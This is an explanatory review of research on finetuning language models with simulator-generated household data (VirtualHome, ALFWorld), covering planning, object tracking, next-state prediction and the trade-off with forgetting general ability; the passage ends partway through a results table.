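# Adding Embodied Knowledge to Language Models Without Losing General Language Ability

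## What text-trained models lack and what finetuning can damage

Language models learn most of their abilities from text. To get a model to plan household chores, play a game or control a robot, researchers often train it further on embodied data, which records an agent's actions in a physical or simulated environment and their results. This training usually makes the model better at the recorded tasks but tends to make it worse at things it could do before, such as answering questions, describing images or solving mathematics problems.

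Embodied data can add knowledge such as the fact that a carried object goes where its carrier goes. Suppose Tom picks up an apple in the kitchen, carries it to the living room and puts it down. Mary, who has been in the bedroom, comes in, takes the apple and walks to the bathroom. Which rooms has the apple been in, and in what order? The answer is the kitchen, the living room and the bathroom. A reader has to infer that the apple reached the bathroom because Mary was carrying it, and leave out the bedroom because she did not have it yet. *Language Models Meet World Models* (Xiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 200 questions of this type. It scored each answer by the longest sequence of rooms that also appeared in the same order in the correct answer (gaps allowed), divided by the length of the longer of the two lists. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-J, an open model with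 six billion parameters, scored 33.86, and the ChatGPT of the time scored 59.53.

Embodied knowledge is what a person uses to answer such questions and act on the answers. It includes knowing where objects are and that they still exist when nobody can see them, which psychologists call object permanence. It also includes knowing the effects of actions, such as that opening a closed cupboard lets you put a cup in it, and the steps of ordinary plans, such as fetching the plates before setting the table.

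Xiang and colleagues attribute the failures to the training data. They hypothesize that a model trained only on text lacks robust embodied knowledge because it has no experience of moving through rooms, handling objects or keeping track of a changing scene. This is plausible, partly because writers leave out what readers can infer. For example, a story in which Tom carries an apple out of the kitchen will rarely mention that the apple is no longer there.

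### How the models are trained

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Training software feeds the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Write $x_i$ for the token at position $i$ in a text of $N$ tokens, and $x_{<i}$ for all the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is then the product of these single predictions:

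$$p(\text{text}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Supervised finetuning continues the procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, each with an input and a desired answer. For example, the input could be the apple story and the answer its list of rooms. Finetuning changes weights that also support the model's other abilities, so it risks catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities. That loss is measured against the base model, which is the pretrained model before training on embodied data.

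A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and outputs text. Finetuning a VLM to output actions for a robot or a game character produces a vision-language-action model (VLA). An action for a robot arm can be as few as seven numbers, six for the gripper's position and orientation and one for opening or closing it. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term VLA to RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model that output robot actions as text tokens. The pretrained part of a VLA is its backbone. Some VLAs are little more than a backbone, while others add a separate network that turns the backbone's internal features into motor commands.

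### Two meanings of "world model"

Xiang and colleagues use "world model" to mean a simulator, a program that computes the effects of actions. Their simulator is VirtualHome, a virtual household built on a game engine. It represents the state of the household as a collection of objects and relations, such as "apple on table", and updates that state when an agent acts, for example by grabbing the apple.

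Much of the recent literature uses the same words for a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, complains that the meaning remains "surprisingly ambiguous" and settles on a broad definition, under which a world model is any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports prediction or decisions. The version that matters most for acting is a conditional probability,

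$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions so far, $a_t$ is the action the agent now takes, $o_{t+1}$ is the observation that follows and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.

A simulator's results are always correct under its own rules, but it covers only the objects and actions its programmers built in. A learned predictor can produce a prediction for any input in the right format, though the prediction may be wrong. The two are often combined by training the predictor on records from the simulator.

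### How much text alone teaches

One argument against Xiang and colleagues' hypothesis is that text describes many events, actions and consequences, so a model that predicts it well may have to represent some of what it describes. Zhu considers an episode written as a task followed by alternating observations and actions. Next-token prediction on this sequence amounts to learning how to act where an action comes next, and to learning a world model, in the predictive sense, where an observation comes next. Zhu does not take this as proof that ordinary pretraining is enough, because a model can produce plausible sequences without accurately representing what actions do, particularly after unusual actions or over many steps.

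*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that models can learn a lot from text. The models read short stories in which a character tidies a room and moves up to four objects between containers. Each story had two possible continuations, only one of which fit an object's last location, and a model was correct if it gave that one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. People doing a comparable two-choice task, under time limits, scored 79.3%. In Pythia, a family of open models trained mostly on natural language, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and it reached the human level at 410 million. Two newer models of about 70 billion parameters were close to perfect. Replacing ordinary objects such as keys and books with made-up words,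 or with absurd objects such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not simply relying on which words tend to occur together.

Drożdż and Heilbron also found that base models did no better than chance when they had to write out the location themselves. Some of GPT-J's poor score on the apple puzzle may therefore reflect trouble with answering questions rather than missing knowledge of where the apple went. Their own test may overstate the models' ability, since its stories are only a few sentences long. The pretraining data of all the small models also contains some program code, which earlier studies had credited with much of this ability, so the results don't show what a model would learn from prose alone.

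Models can also reach correct answers by an unreliable method. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models as they solved puzzles about seven boxes, with instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activity. In CodeLlama-13B, a model with extra training on code, probes for the location of each mentioned object stayed below 30% accuracy at the end of the puzzle, where chance is about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box the question asked about came close to 90%, where chance is 50%. The model keeps no running record of all the boxes and gathers the relevant facts only once the question is clear.

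That isn't necessarily a defect, since an agent can ask the question again at every step. How the models handle removal is more worrying. When an instruction removes an object from a box, the model attaches a signal that suppresses the object's name, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of error from this mechanism and then found them in the models' answers.

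Predicting the result of an action is even harder for models that are only prompted. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict the next state of ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, and accepted only exact matches with the environment's output. GPT-5 was right 35% of the time without examples and 67% with three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best among the prompted models, at 77%. Two open models with seven and eight billion parameters exceeded 99% after finetuning on recorded episodes.

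The gap is large, but missing embodied knowledge explains only part of it. Three examples can teach a model little about how households work, so much of GPT-5's initial shortfall must come from unfamiliarity with the environment's conventions and phrasing. GPT-5 also completed 91% of its tasks as an agent in ALFWorld, which it could not have done if it badly misunderstood what doors and drawers do. Long sequences are a separate weakness. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that the errors of language-based predictors compound as the predicted sequence grows.

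The strongest general models of late 2026 can control robots with no robot-specific training. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 391 simulated tasks. The model solved 77% when it could read the simulator's full state and restart at will. It solved 30% under conditions closer to those of a real robot, with only sensor readings and, on most tasks, no restarts. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) kept the same model and changed only the software around it, for instance by adding depth estimates to the camera images. The model's score on a two-armed manipulation benchmark rose from 29.7 to 50.3. Because these models also learn from images and other data, their results can't show what a model learns from text alone. They do show that a low score on a physical task is poor evidence of missing knowledge, since the same model can do far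 better with different inputs and more chances to retry.

This evidence supports only a weaker version of Xiang and colleagues' hypothesis. Text gives even small models a usable grasp of where things are in a short story. Text is much less reliable for teaching them the exact effects of actions in a particular environment, which is where finetuning on embodied data adds most.

Speed is another reason to finetune. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), a frontier model wrote control programs for two tasks with a gift box. Finetuning π0.5, a small VLA, on 1,000 successful runs of those programs raised its success rate from 0% to 53%. This matched the success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 controlling the robot step by step, but π0.5 took about two minutes per task, while Opus 5.5 took about 29.

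### Measuring the trade-off

Whether finetuning has paid off depends on two quantities, measured on the same model: its embodied skill and its general ability, meaning what the base model could do outside embodied tasks. Skill is usually a success rate or a test score. For general ability researchers use question-answering, reasoning or image-description tests, or else perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text:

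$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $x_{<i}$ are the tokens before $x_i$. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity takes little compute and detects small changes, but it covers only text like the test sample and does not directly measure performance on mathematics or images. Comparisons are safest between versions of one model, because different models may divide text into tokens differently.

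Xiang and colleagues report both quantities for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo before and after finetuning on household data from their simulator. They used three methods to limit the damage. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier abilities. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added weights. A KL penalty discourages outputs that differ from the base model's.

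| Version of GPT-Neo | Object tracking (0–100) | Counting (% correct) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.80 | 22.68 | 4.120 |
| EWC and LoRA | 85.91 | 28.87 | 4.193 |
| LoRA | 87.28 | 27.84 | 4.360 |
| EWC | 95.96 | 55.67 | 4.995 |
| LoRA with KL penalty | 63.59 | 49.48 | 5.029 |

One version dominates another if it is at least as good on both quantities and strictly better on one. The versions that no other version dominates form the Pareto frontier. When the skill is tracking objects, LoRA with the KL penalty is off the frontier because EWC alone tracks better and has lower perplexity. The other four versions are on it, and among them, better tracking comes with worse text prediction. Which of the four is best depends on the use. Someone building a household planner that never has to chat might accept a perplexity of 4.995, but someone building an assistant probably would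 not.

The result also depends on which skill is tested. If counting replaces tracking, plain LoRA is no longer on the frontier, because EWC combined with LoRA beats it on both measures. But the counting difference is only two questions out of 194, so another set of questions could easily put plain LoRA back on the frontier. A claim that one method "preserves general ability" better than another therefore depends on the tests used for both the new skill and general ability.

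### Why a robot needs general ability

Outside the laboratory, people phrase requests in ways that no demonstration covered and ask for objects that the robot has never handled. The backbone's pretraining is the main source of help with both, but the evidence for its value is narrow. Kadam and Parsa describe experiments in which the developers of π0.5 removed one source of training data at a time. General web data helped mainly with objects that were absent from the robot data, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant.

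General models that control robots without any finetuning provide stronger evidence for the same conclusion. In *VIA* (2026), the same control interface achieved success rates of 38%, 73% and 100% with three successively stronger OpenAI models. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, reports that Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on a test of physical and spatial reasoning. Rao also reports that the model, without training for the task, used a robot arm to set a fallen mug upright and put a napkin inside it.

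Common robot benchmarks can fail to reveal a loss of language ability. Scores on LIBERO, the simulation benchmark that VLA developers report most often, are near the maximum. Kadam and Parsa cite a follow-up test in which changing the camera angle or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and many models largely ignored the instruction. A VLA that succeeds without using its instructions can lose much of its language ability without its benchmark score falling.

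## Teaching household knowledge from a simulator

Xiang and colleagues trained a language model on short texts generated from a simulated home. Software agents acted in the home, and a program recorded what happened as text. People supplied the household activities and their goals, but did not have to write example plans or solve example puzzles for the training set.

### How VirtualHome represents a home

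VirtualHome, the simulator they used, was developed because ordinary instructions leave out steps that a robot needs. A person who tells a friend to switch on the television and watch it from the sofa does not mention picking up the remote control or sitting down. Puig, Ra and colleagues (*VirtualHome*, 2018) paid online workers to describe household activities and rewrite the descriptions as programs that spell out every step. They collected 2,821 programs, with an average of 11.6 steps each. Each step names an action, the objects it involves and a number that distinguishes objects of the same kind, so `[SwitchOn] <television> (1)` switches on television number 1. They also provided six furnished virtual homes, averaging 357 objects each, where a virtual character could act out the most common steps.

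Besides object locations, VirtualHome stores each object's current condition, such as open or closed, and what a character can do with it, such as grab it or eat it (*VECSR*, 2025). Xiang and colleagues list 36 actions, from walking and grabbing to scrubbing and plugging things in.

They express a goal as a set of predicates, which are statements that are true or false of the current state. For example, the goal of setting the table is `ON(fork, table)` and `ON(plate, table)`, and an agent has achieved it once both are true. The activities and goals came from RobotHow, the knowledge base of housework created in VirtualHome.

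RobotHow also contains human-written plans, but Xiang and colleagues kept those for testing. Such plans have gaps even when people try to be thorough. When Puig and colleagues had workers check 100 of the plans, the workers rated 64% as complete, 28% as lacking minor steps and 8% as lacking crucial ones, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. Plans found by running actions in the simulator don't omit steps that the simulator's rules require.

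### Searching for plans and exploring at random

The search method was Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree whose root is the starting state and whose branches are actions. Each round of the search follows promising actions down the tree, adds an untried one, runs further actions in the simulator and then uses the reward to update the estimated value of every action along the path. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Through Experience*, who later reused the method, give the rule for choosing among actions. In state $s$, the search takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

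$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's estimated value, $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the action there, and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours actions that have worked well, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried.

The reward is simple. The planner earns 2 points at any step that satisfies at least one remaining goal predicate, and every step costs 0.1 points. Suppose a plate and a fork are on the kitchen counter and the goal is to have both on the table. An agent could walk to the counter, grab the plate, grab the fork, walk to the table, put down the plate and put down the fork. These six steps satisfy two predicates, one at a time, so the plan earns

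$$2 \times 2 - 6 \times 0.1 = 3.4$$

Carrying the two objects over separately takes eight steps and earns 3.2, so the search favors the shorter plan. Once a predicate is satisfied, the planner removes it from the goal so that an agent can't keep collecting points by repeatedly lifting the plate and putting it back. The reward as described has a small flaw, because the agent loses nothing if a later action takes the plate off the table.

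In random exploration, one or more agents wander through the home without a goal and perform random actions while the software records each object's path and final location. With several agents, one may pick up what another has put down, which produces stories like the one about Tom, Mary and the apple. Many recorded actions are unrelated to the object in question, so a model has to learn to ignore them.

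### Turning the records into training text

Xiang and colleagues wrote a text template for every action, so that `[PutIn]` with two objects becomes "Put [one object] in [the other]." They then made four kinds of exercise from the records.

| Training task | Source of the records | What the model receives | What it must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Search | An activity and the state of some relevant objects | The steps, in order |
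| Activity recognition | Search | A plan | The activity's name |
| Counting | Random exploration | A series of actions and a location | How many objects are there, and which |
| Object path tracking | Random exploration | A series of actions and an object | The rooms it was in, in order |

In the paper's format for plan generation, an instruction and a few solved examples of the same kind come before the question. For the table-setting example, the question would be "How to set up table? Given items include counter, table, plate, fork. The plate and fork are on the counter." The answer would be "Walk to counter. Grab plate. Grab fork. Walk to table. Put plate on table. Put fork on table."

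The models learned the answers by supervised finetuning, with a weight for each task. With the four tasks numbered $k = 1$ to $4$, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the correct answer and $w_k$ is the weight of task $k$. Xiang and colleagues set the weight to 0.7 for activity recognition and 1.0 for the other three tasks. Their published equation omits the minus sign. Training minimises the loss, so without the sign it would push the probability of correct answers down, and the models' results leave little doubt that this is a misprint.

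The loss covers only the answer, so the model is not trained to predict the story in the prompt. None of the exercises involve next-state prediction, which means predicting what the environment shows after each action. To limit forgetting, Xiang and colleagues combined EWC with LoRA. Training on a single consumer graphics card took 40 minutes for GPT-Neo and 220 minutes for GPT-J.

### What the models gained

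Xiang and colleagues built 11 tests for these skills. Four measure plan generation and differ in whether the activities appear in training and whether the prompt includes irrelevant details. The table below gives the plan generation scores for new activities without irrelevant details, along with scores for the other seven tests. Each cell shows the score before and after training, and the last column gives the scores of GPT-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model of the time.

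| Test | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-J 6B | OPT 13B | LLaMA 13B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for new activities | 17.64 → 49.27 | 34.22 → 49.58 | 29.34 → 45.11 | 38.78 → 47.44 | 41.01 |
| Choosing a relevant object | 70.11 → 72.41 | 77.78 → 85.44 | 81.61 → 84.29 | 81.99 → 86.59 | 83.91 |
| Choosing an irrelevant object | 38.27 → 41.98 | 35.19 → 39.51 | 43.21 → 40.21 | 43.21 → 30.25 | 87.65 |
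| Naming an activity from a plan | 69.22 → 85.43 | 87.98 → 88.52 | 89.07 → 91.44 | 90.53 → 91.80 | 95.05 |
| Naming an activity from the final state | 56.49 → 66.03 | 69.08 → 74.43 | 67.94 → 70.61 | 74.05 → 68.32 | 83.59 |
| Counting | 22.68 → 28.87 | 30.41 → 67.01 | 20.01 → 62.37 | 29.38 → 79.38 | 66.49 |
| Tracking an object's path | 30.80 → 85.91 | 33.86 → 98.67 | 33.49 → 96.28 | 38.82 → 96.99 | 59.53 |
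| Room before or after another | 22.50 → 33.50 | 30.00 → 34.50 | 37.00 → 33.00 | 28.50 → 79.00 | 67.50 |

The largest gains were in path tracking, where all four models started below 40 and finished above 85. Counting also improved greatly in the three bigger models. Their performance at naming an activity from a plan changed little, since they were already right about 90% of the time.

Plan scores are harder to interpret because they use Rouge-L, which compares a generated plan with a human-written one by the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order. Two people can reasonably write very different plans for the same task. When Puig and colleagues compared pairs of human-written programs, the longest shared sequence of steps averaged about a quarter of the longer program's length for making coffee and 8% for folding laundry. A good plan can therefore score badly, and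 a model that has learned the simulator's phrasing has an advantage.

Human judgement gives better evidence that planning improved. Xiang and colleagues sampled 150 tasks and had three people judge 50 each on whether the generated plan could complete the task. They report that base GPT-J succeeded on 24.0% and the trained model on 62.4%. The second figure cannot be an exact share of 150 plans, but a small counting error would not change the conclusion that the trained model wrote far more workable plans. More than a third of its plans still failed.

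The evaluation also included eight tests from bAbI, an existing collection of short artificial puzzles, with two solved examples in each prompt. GPT-J improved on seven of the eight.

| bAbI test | GPT-J before | GPT-J after | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 65.16 | 68.98 | 96.27 |
| Two supporting facts | 40.48 | 26.08 | 47.33 |
| Three supporting facts | 22.46 | 30.41 | 16.82 |
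| Counting | 41.39 | 69.08 | 93.96 |
| Lists and sets | 34.74 | 84.99 | 76.84 |
| Simple negation | 42.80 | 63.95 | 93.66 |
| Order in time | 36.96 | 59.42 | 61.63 |
| Relative position | 49.70 | 53.23 | 58.38 |

Some of these gains probably come from learning how to answer questions. The negation test asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether Fred is in the office, so guessing scores about 50%. Base GPT-J scored below that, which failing to track Fred doesn't fully explain. Training the model on thousands of neat question-and-answer pairs would help with this even if the pairs weren't about households.

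In their abstract, Xiang and colleagues report an average improvement of 64.28% over 18 tasks. Their result tables have 19 rows, and they do not explain which one they left out or how they combined the models' results. Over all 19 rows, the relative gains average about 46% for GPT-J and 74% for GPT-Neo. Averages of relative gains depend heavily on the tests where the base model did worst. GPT-J's relative gain is 191% in path tracking but less than 1% in naming activities, where its score rose from 87.98 to 88.52, or three more correct answers out of 549.

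### What got worse

GPT-J's score on puzzles with two supporting facts fell from 40.48 to 26.08, the most awkward result in the study. GPT-Neo's score fell as well, from 33.43 to 30.82. In one of these puzzles, John is in the playground and picks up a football, Bob goes to the kitchen, and the question is where the football is. The model has to work out that the ball is wherever John is, which is what the path-tracking exercises were supposed to teach. Xiang and colleagues mention the exception but do not explain it. The training may have taught the models to recite an object's whole history, which would get in the way when the question is only about its present location.

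LLaMA-13B's accuracy on questions about irrelevant objects fell from 43.21% to 30.25%, or from 70 correct answers to 49 out of 162. In these questions the model picks the object that has nothing to do with an activity, such as a toothbrush for watching television. Xiang and colleagues included them because a model that has only memorised which words occur together can do well at choosing the relevant object but will fail at choosing the irrelevant one. LLaMA-13B got better at choosing relevant objects and worse at choosing irrelevant ones, so by that standard it became more reliant on word association. This is likely given the training data, which repeatedly pairs activities with the objects they need and contains no examples of choosing an object that doesn't belong.

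Other losses were smaller. OPT-13B got worse at picking out irrelevant objects and at naming the room before or after another, and LLaMA-13B got worse at inferring an activity from the final state. These tests all measure household knowledge, so a model can lose some embodied skill during embodied training, apart from any loss of general ability.

The finetuning method also matters. When Xiang and colleagues finetuned GPT-J without their protective method, its counting accuracy fell to 16.49%, about half the base model's, and its accuracy in choosing relevant objects fell from 77.78% to 51.34%. It scored only 46.25 on path tracking, even though that was one of the training tasks. The training records can't be the cause, since GPT-J reached 97.22 on path tracking with LoRA alone.

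### Testing the claim of generalisation

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models absorbed knowledge and did not simply memorise their training examples. Their best evidence is that GPT-J scored 51.23 on plans for activities it had trained on and 49.58 on plans for new ones, so what it learned carried over. When the prompt also described irrelevant objects, such as a switched-on television in a request to make coffee, GPT-J still scored 48.94 on trained activities and 45.60 on new ones.

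GPT-J mostly failed a harder test, which changed the form of the question. After training, it could list the rooms an object had passed through almost perfectly. But when asked where the object had been just before or after a given room, it was right only 34.5% of the time, even though the full list contains the answer. LLaMA-13B did much better on the same questions, rising from 28.5% to 79.0%, so whether the skill carried over seems to depend on the base model.

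Xiang and colleagues also retrained GPT-Neo four times, each time leaving out one training task. Without plan generation, the model's plan score was 14.48 instead of 49.70, lower than the base model's 21.25. Without activity recognition, its accuracy in naming activities was 48.63% instead of 85.43%, also well below the base model's. Without path tracking, its tracking score was 29.90, about the same as the base model's. The model therefore learned these three skills almost entirely from the tasks that trained them directly, and training only on the other tasks made it worse at the first two.

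By contrast, leaving out the counting exercises raised GPT-Neo's counting accuracy from 28.87% to 35.05%. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to count from the other tasks. That is possible, but the difference is only 12 questions out of 194, and GPT-Neo had barely learned to count in the first place.

The tests are also worded much like the training data. Xiang and colleagues built all 11 of their own tests from RobotHow's plans or VirtualHome records, so the rooms, objects and phrases were familiar from training. bAbI is independent of the simulator, but its stories closely resemble the path-tracking exercises: in both, people with common first names "went", "moved" or "travelled" to rooms and picked things up. The bAbI test least like the training data concerns the relative positions of coloured shapes. GPT-J's score on it rose only from 49.70 to 53.23, hardly better than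 guessing.

The comparison with ChatGPT is weaker than it sounds. GPT-J beat GPT-3.5-turbo on seven of the 11 tests, but four of those were the plan-generation tests, which reward familiar phrasing. It won the counting test by one question and the test on relevant objects by four. Only its win on path tracking was large and convincing. GPT-3.5-turbo was also a poor planner by the standards of the following year. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) ran models' plans in a revised version of VirtualHome and checked whether they achieved the goal. GPT-3.5-turbo succeeded on 24.9% of tasks, compared with 76% to 78% for the best models of 2024.

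Zhang and colleagues gave the 11 tests to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model with no household finetuning. GPT-4o matched or nearly matched the finetuned GPT-J on plans and relevant objects, and beat it on counting by 78.43% to 67.01%. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model finetuned for less than four hours, kept a clear lead over the much larger GPT-4o only in path tracking, with 98.67 against 81.23.

### Learning from failed plans and scaling up

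Xiang and colleagues trained only on successful plans and on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to unsuccessful plans and larger models. They call the aim "episodic grounding", meaning that a model learns from specific past experiences and applies them to new tasks. Like Xiang and colleagues, they collected plans in VirtualHome using Monte Carlo tree search with the same rewards, but they also kept the searches that did not reach their goals. They also added plans padded with repeated or useless steps as further examples of what to avoid.

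Finetuning a very large model is expensive, so they trained a small one and transferred the change in its behaviour. Let $\pi^N$ be the small model's probabilities before training, $\pi^E$ its probabilities after training and $\pi^L$ those of the large model. For each next token $y_m$, the adjusted probability is

$$\bar{\pi}(y_m \mid y_{<m}, x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi^L(y_m \mid y_{<m}, x) \times \frac{\pi^E(y_m \mid y_{<m}, x)}{\pi^N(y_m \mid y_{<m}, x)}$$

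where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, say the next step can only be "Open" or "Grab", and the cupboard is closed. The large model gives "Open" a probability of 0.3. Training has raised the small model's probability for "Open" from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered "Grab" from 0.8 to 0.4. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for "Open" and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for "Grab". After rescaling, "Open" has a probability of 0.72, and the large model now opens the cupboard first.

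Zhang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to match these adjusted probabilities. They then used a form of preference optimisation to make successful plans more likely relative to failed or padded plans for the same task. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point. For the 405-billion-parameter version, they adjusted only the output probabilities, not the weights, using the change they had measured in the 70-billion-parameter model.

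The individual test scores for the 70-billion-parameter model don't support its reported improvement. Zhang and colleagues report that its average over the 11 tests rose from 67.48 to 73.34, but the 11 scores they list for the trained model average only 65.3, which is lower than before training. Much of the loss comes from questions about irrelevant objects, where accuracy fell from 76.50% to 38.33%. LLaMA-13B had the same problem on a smaller scale. The drop isn't inevitable, though, because the older Llama 2 of the same size improved on these questions from 33.95% to 72.53% with the full method.

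The 405-billion-parameter model's individual scores average 75.1, compared with 70.9 for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues do not report a score for this model without the adjustment, so we cannot tell how much of the lead comes from household experience and how much from size.

The smallest Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, benefited most clearly. Ordinary finetuning on the household data raised its path-tracking score from 68.21 to 96.48 and its counting accuracy from 47.49% to 81.65%. It also got better at naming the room before or after another, from 64.12% to 80.50%, which GPT-J had hardly managed. Its accuracy on irrelevant objects stayed about the same. A better base model apparently started with more of the knowledge and made better use of the training.

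Zhang and colleagues also tested longer plans in new settings. With only a few examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on more than 60% of two-step plans but fewer than 30% of eight-step plans. The trained version stayed above 70% up to eight steps, and the 405-billion-parameter version was still above 70% at twelve steps. This suggests that household training helps models keep long plans consistent, an ability the 11 tests barely measure.

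Zhang and colleagues made the new settings by renaming objects, so that a remote control becomes a magic wand in a fairy-tale cottage and a sofa becomes a lounger on a spaceship. Their printed list for the medieval castle is identical to the one for the Wild West, including the saloon and the whiskey. The actions and their effects stay the same in every setting, so the test can show that a model has learned more than the names of objects, but not that it could cope with a home where things work differently.

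### How current models handle household tasks

The tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues show what kinds of mistakes models still made in 2024 without household training. On VirtualHome tasks, the most common error in the best models' plans was a missing step, found in about 14% of the plans by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Typical examples are taking something out of a container without opening it, or walking away without first standing up. Models also took everyday language too literally. Given the task of serving a meal, every model set the goal of putting the chicken on the table, when it should have been on a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table" and assume the plate, so this error fits the idea that models learn less from text about things its writers leave out.

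Small models still did poorly on the same kind of VirtualHome test. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that two open models with seven billion parameters produced successful action sequences for only 14% and 32% of tasks. Sampling several answers and looking for agreement among them raised these rates to 33% and 36%, so the extra computation closed little of the gap to larger models.

The strongest models of late 2026 easily solve many of these tasks. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models, none of them finetuned for the tasks, on 157 planning tasks, including 21 from VirtualHome. Only eight tasks were solved by all ten models, and seven of those were from VirtualHome. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 126 tasks, including 84 of the 94 from VirtualHome or ScienceWorld, a text-based environment for science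 experiments.

VirtualHome is easy partly because these tasks describe the home in symbols, so a model doesn't have to recognise anything in an image. Of 40 household tasks that used images, Astra solved 29, Gemini 4 Argon solved 30, and the three open-weight models each solved between four and eight. Much of the remaining difficulty comes from interpreting images of the home and from the details of a particular simulator. In one task, a model cleaned a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub but failed because the goal required the tub's basin, which that simulator treats as a separate object. Another model made the same mistake but moved the soap after detecting that the task was incomplete.

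VirtualHome greatly simplifies physical actions such as sitting down. "Sit on sofa" is a single action there, and a model only has to put it in the right place in its plan. A model can therefore succeed by knowing that people sit down before watching television, even if it can't get a body onto the sofa. Huang and colleagues also used an environment in which an agent has to find a seat, approach it and end up seated. All ten models failed all eight of its sitting tasks, although Gemini 4 Argon got within 20 centimetres of the seat and issued the command to sit in seven of them, and Astra did so in five. The checker's output did not show which condition they had missed, so some of the failures may come from a strict test.

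## Training models to predict what an action will do

Next-state prediction, which Xiang and colleagues did not use, trains a model to predict the text an environment will return, given the current state and an action. The environment's actual response is the correct answer. Any action, even a useless one, yields a training example, so the data needs no human plans or grading.

Most of this research uses ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks from an older visual benchmark. The agent reads a description of what is in front of it and types short commands such as "go to desk 1". Its task may be to move one object or two of the same kind, to clean, heat or cool an object before moving it, or to look at an object under a lamp. A home can have more than 50 places to search.

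Write $s$ for the text of the current state, $a$ for the action and $s'$ for the text that comes back. The loss is the usual next-token loss, applied only to $s'$:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(s,a,s')} \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s, a, s'_{<i})$$

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must put two books on a bed. The agent is at a desk with three books on it. If it takes a book, the model is trained to predict a line reporting that the agent now has the book. If it types "examine drawer 1", the command fails and the target is "Nothing happens."

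Suppose the untrained model predicts a description of the drawer and gives "Nothing" a probability of 0.05. The rest of the sentence is then easy to predict, so it gives "happens" 0.9 and the full stop 0.99. The loss is −ln 0.05 − ln 0.9 − ln 0.99 ≈ 3.11, of which the first word contributes 3.00. If training raises the probability of "Nothing" to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.34. To lower the loss this much across many examples, the model has to learn when commands fail, which is useful to an agent.

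Models learn less from other targets. For example, when an agent first reaches a countertop, ALFWorld lists every object on it with a number. A model cannot predict that list unless it has memorised the room, but every item still adds to the loss.

### Trying actions the expert avoided

Expert demonstrations contain few failures, so a model trained only to imitate them gets few examples of what a wrong action does. Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one that trained models on failed VirtualHome plans) went back to each state in a set of demonstrations and ran other actions from there. At each of 21,031 expert steps in ALFWorld, they ran the expert's action and eight others drawn at random from a list of available commands, which gave 189,279 transitions. In several other environments, the model proposed the alternative actions.

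The model first learns to predict the results of all these actions, and then the same weights are trained to imitate the expert. One network can learn both tasks because, as Zhu points out, both are next-token prediction. Knowledge from the first stage is meant to improve the choice of actions in the second. The finished agent doesn't have to write out a prediction before it acts.

Zhang and colleagues used the same transitions in a second method, which they call self-reflection. The model sees the result of each alternative action and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains on the explanation and the expert's action. The table gives success rates in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

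| Environment and model | Prompting only | Imitation | State prediction, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.6 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
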